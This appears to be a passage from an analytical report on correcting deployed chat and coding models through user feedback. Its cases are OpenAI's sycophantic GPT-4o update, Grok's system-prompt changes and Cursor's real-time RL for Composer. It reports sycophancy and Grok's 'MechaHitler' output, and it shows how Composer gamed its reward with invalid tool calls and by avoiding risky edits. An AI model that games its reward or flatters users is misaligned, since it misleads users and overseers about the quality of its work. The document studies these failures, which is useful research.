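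Results from a small model can show that a mechanism is possible, as when feedback doubled the effect of steering the same number of tokens, but they don't provide settings for a larger model. In the tests by Skifstad and colleagues, PID Steering reduced toxicity on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but not on Qwen-2.5-14B, and capping used different layers in each of its two models. A company would have to remeasure the lever's effect on its own model, with its own prompts and tools. Before a randomized test, it could calculate the corrections on live traffic without applying them, to get a rough estimate of how often the lever would reach its limit.

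Most of these tests also took their prompts from datasets or fixed scripts, so no users could learn to get around the controller or change their questions because of it. The measurements arrived immediately, whereas a company may have to wait for people to judge a sample of refusals. That delay limits the gain of the slower loop that relies on those judgments, however well a faster controller performs inside the model. Evidence about such slow loops has to come from companies that corrected released models while people were using them.

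## What happened when companies corrected released models from user data?

OpenAI, xAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have corrected models that people were already using. Most of the public details come from the companies or from journalists. The companies didn't describe their work in terms of control theory, so treating each case as a feedback loop is an analogy.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

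On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, although OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* called the changes to the model's replies subtle.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and this one added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That addition and other changes, such as better use of memory, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

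An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do more damage together. Let f be the amount of flattery. Suppose the primary signal subtracts f²/2 from the score and the users' ratings add f. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, training maximizes

w·f − (1 − w)·f²/2,

which is highest at f = w/(1 − w). With w = 0.1, f is 0.11. If three separate changes each add 0.1 to w, f is 0.43, almost four times as much. Tests of each change by itself would not reveal the extra flattery.

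Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. But the A/B test also relied on thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users' approval was therefore part of both the reward and the test, and a larger test would only have measured it more precisely. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no deployment test for it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, which was the one warning that didn't come from a metric. OpenAI launched anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

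OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, about three days after the rollout began, OpenAI made its first correction by changing the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The prompt change was quick, but OpenAI could only estimate its effect. The rollback was slower but needed no estimate of the loop gain, because OpenAI already knew how the old version behaved. But a rollback works only when the company's own release caused the problem, so it can't undo a shift in what users ask.

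OpenAI promised to let behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

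That last change makes the metric more meaningful but also slower. If OpenAI updated a model every month and measured satisfaction over three months, the measurement would partly describe versions it had already replaced. A controller using such a metric has to make smaller corrections, so it still needs a faster measurement to catch a bad release.

That June, OpenAI had a suitable measurement for another model, o4-mini. Automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, and OpenAI rolled back the new version less than a week after deploying it. The update was supposed to improve the length of responses, so OpenAI caught the problem through a metric that the update was not meant to change.

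### ChatGPT's tone from GPT-5 to GPT-6

Over the next year and a half, OpenAI repeatedly changed ChatGPT's tone, sometimes in opposite directions. This could be an oscillation, in which delayed corrections overshoot a fixed target. But the tone would also move back and forth if OpenAI kept changing the target, even if it hit each new target.

| Date | Announced change | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
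| April 28, 2025 | rollback of the GPT-4o update | less flattering |
| August 15, 2025 | GPT-5 becomes friendlier | warmer |
| October 3, 2025 | GPT-5 Instant responds better to users in distress | safer |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 is warmer by default | warmer |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational | warmer |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured | cooler |
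| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant is less overbearing and refuses less | cooler |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teaser phrases | plainer |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant writes fewer long or bullet-heavy answers | plainer |
| August 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol corrects users when agreeing would not help | less agreeable |
| October 29, 2026 | GPT-6 for free users becomes more concise | less flattering |

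Part of this record looks like overshoot. According to a statement quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 because users had found it too formal. It added more warmth in November and January. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe," overbearing and preachy, and sometimes made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions.

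OpenAI's attitude to the phrase "Take a breath" changed after GPT‑5.1. *GPT‑5.1* (2025) illustrated the new, more empathetic tone with an answer to someone who had spilled coffee before a meeting. The answer ended with "Take a breath. You're good." Less than four months later, OpenAI said it was cutting back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

But the complaints were about different things. Users called GPT-5 too formal and GPT-5.2 Instant presumptuous, and neither fault is simply the opposite of GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI also said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy when it made GPT-5 warmer, so it was measuring flattery separately from warmth. For the October 2025 update, OpenAI used expert judgment as the standard instead of user approval. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that responses falling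 short of the desired behavior had decreased by 65 to 80 percent.

OpenAI changed some of the targets explicitly. In October 2025, it revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, to discourage language that could foster emotional reliance on the model. GPT-5.1 offered eight preset styles, from "Professional" to "Quirky," which replaced a single target with several. A year later, another revision of the Model Spec removed most of the detailed guidance on style, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

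The system being controlled also kept changing, because OpenAI moved ChatGPT through at least seven model versions between August 2025 and October 2026. GPT-6 reached paying users on October 7, 2026, and began reaching free users the next day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Three weeks later, in its latest correction for flattery, OpenAI reduced flattering language in the version for free users and in the model that some paying users get after reaching their message limits, but left the main paid model unchanged. This looks more like a correction for one new model than a delayed swing caused by earlier corrections.

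Independent tests can't settle the question, because nobody has published the same measurement of ChatGPT for all these releases. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested the chat product and found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and pushed back more, but still showed nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. The paper also compared its October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API, the interface for programmers, with another group's results from August, and found that the model's behavior had completely reversed. Either the model or some detail of the testing had changed, so a difference between two test dates is weak evidence about a particular release.

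API tests may also misjudge how sycophantic a model is in its chat interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared answers from chat interfaces and APIs. On one of its four measures, the gap was larger for ChatGPT-5.3 than for any of the three other models. This limits the value of the broadest survey, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which tested 102 models from 17 companies through their APIs and found no trend toward more sycophancy over time. A flat trend across the industry could also hide swings at individual companies.

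*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports results from the same test on three generations of Google's models. Average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0. The rise was statistically clear but small, and three generations are too few to distinguish an oscillation from one bad release that Google then corrected.

Users' complaints can also alternate between flattery and coldness when the loop has no delay. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models with a system prompt instructing them to prioritize accuracy. All eight became less sycophantic but also failed more often to validate users who deserved it, and about half of these failures were severe. A shorter accuracy prompt had the same side effect in three of four models, and one that explicitly allowed warmth still had it in two. A company that uses such an instruction to reduce flattery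 will hear complaints about coldness right away, and if it then removes the instruction, the flattery will return.

The record fits a series of new models and changed targets better than it fits an oscillation around one fixed target. OpenAI may still have overcorrected for GPT-5's formality, but the direction reversed only about twice in 18 months, too few times to establish a cycle. Running the same conversations through the chat interface after every release would provide the missing evidence.

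OpenAI has also adjusted how long a model reasons before answering, which is easier to measure than tone. On January 10, 2026, it shortened the reasoning time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened a third setting, Extended, by mistake, and didn't restore it until February 4. During those 25 days, anyone studying users' reactions to Extended would have attributed them to the wrong amount of reasoning.

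Companies can use user reports to test a model instead of rewarding it. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI measured errors on conversations that users had flagged as factually wrong. Hallucinations fell by 22.5 percent with web access and by 9.6 percent without it. Some of this improvement is probably a selection effect. If an earlier model got those questions wrong partly by chance, a new model that was no more accurate would still do better on them.

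### Grok's system prompt

The *New York Times* measured how strongly a system prompt can change a deployed model's answers, using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different times in 2025. Because no controller was adjusting the prompts during the test, the test avoids the bias of ordinary operating data. If the underlying model was the same in each run, the differences between the answers are due to the prompt alone.

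With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, which included an instruction to be "politically incorrect," Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, according to the *Times*, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* adds that the differences between subject areas had grown. These shifts would partly cancel in an average over all 41 questions, so a controller that measured only the average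 would underestimate how much the prompt had changed the answers.

xAI could act very quickly. New England Public Media (2025) reports that a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation." Musk said he would "fix that by morning," and the answer became "low fertility rates." Seen as a loop, the metric was a handful of answers that had attracted complaints, and the target was Musk's opinion of what they should be. There was almost no delay, but a few answers say little about how a new instruction will affect the rest.

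*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on July 8 that a new instruction told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Side effects became obvious early that month, when Grok, with the "politically incorrect" instruction in place, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI apologized and withdrew the instruction, introduced a different prompt on July 11, and allowed politically incorrect answers again on July 15. Adding or removing a sentence is a coarse way to adjust a model because there is no halfway setting. xAI could choose milder wording, but it would have to test each version to learn its effect.

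Withdrawing the instruction did not undo all its effects. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler." Grok's earlier output had become part of its input. The posts remained online after xAI changed the prompt, so they could still affect Grok's answers. xAI told Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of earlier versions, and said it would keep monitoring and adjusting.

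### Cursor's five-hour training loop

Cursor updates its model's weights from user feedback almost as quickly as xAI changed a prompt. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. They argue that a company can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but has more trouble simulating the programmer.

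In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release up to 33 versions a week.

Users usually respond to an edit within an hour, so nearly all the training data can come from the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that using data from older versions would increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Delay causes overshoot in the refusal loop in much the same way. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch. As Composer takes on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to be less frequent but more informative, because users will judge a finished result.

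In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code increased by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error or underlying rates. If these are relative changes and 10 percent of messages were dissatisfied follow-ups before, that share would fall to about 9.7 percent. The gain would be small, but a loop that runs several times a day could accumulate many such gains.

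Training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer began to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt scores 2p − 1 on average. Discarding an example has roughly the same effect as scoring it 0, so an invalid call is better than an honest attempt whenever p is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. If they also score −1, an attempt with any chance of success scores better on average. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

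The second problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward would eventually discourage them, so the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop because it was monitoring that share, and changed the reward to keep the share stable.

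A metric like the one in the A/B test could have made this failure look like progress. Suppose Composer receives 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and users keep 90 percent of the easy edits but only 40 percent of the risky ones. They keep 72 easy edits and 8 risky ones, or 80 percent of the total. If Composer instead answers every risky request with a question, it makes only the 80 easy edits, and users keep 72 of them, or 90 percent. The share of edits kept rises by 10 points, even though users get eight fewer edits they want.

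### Do real users expose gaming?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to game its reward, but argue that gaming is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and each attempt to game it reveals a problem to fix, as a bug report would.

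The argument depends on that condition, which did not hold for GPT-4o. Real users gave the thumbs ratings that rewarded flattery, and real users liked the new version in the A/B test. User feedback helped cause the problem, then helped OpenAI recognize it within three days of the rollout.

In Cursor's second failure, users' reactions produced no penalty for the missing edits, so the reward could not have exposed the problem. Cursor discovered it by separately measuring the edit rate. OpenAI had no such measurement for flattery before it launched GPT-4o, and it went ahead despite testers' unease.

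The argument is stronger for code than for conversation. A programmer often finds out within minutes that an edit doesn't work, whereas someone who receives flattering advice may never learn that it was bad. But a patch that hides a fault can stay in the code for months, and a reward based on persistence would count it as a success. Real users can therefore expose gaming when they notice the damage before the reward is calculated and react in a way that lowers the reward.

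Frequent updates also make outside testing harder. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argued that safety evaluations become outdated if a model keeps learning while people use it. In one hypothetical case, users push back when a coding assistant refuses a request, and most have legitimate reasons. An assistant trained to satisfy them gradually refuses less, until the results of the original refusal test no longer describe its behavior.

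Cursor's method is less extreme, because the weights stay fixed between releases and the company tests each version. But if an outside evaluation took a week, Cursor could replace the model more than 30 times before the evaluation was finished. The Oxford initiative suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a model drifts beyond a set limit from the version that evaluators tested. Testing the live model continuously has the same drawback as acting on every audit, because the tests can become part of the feedback loop.
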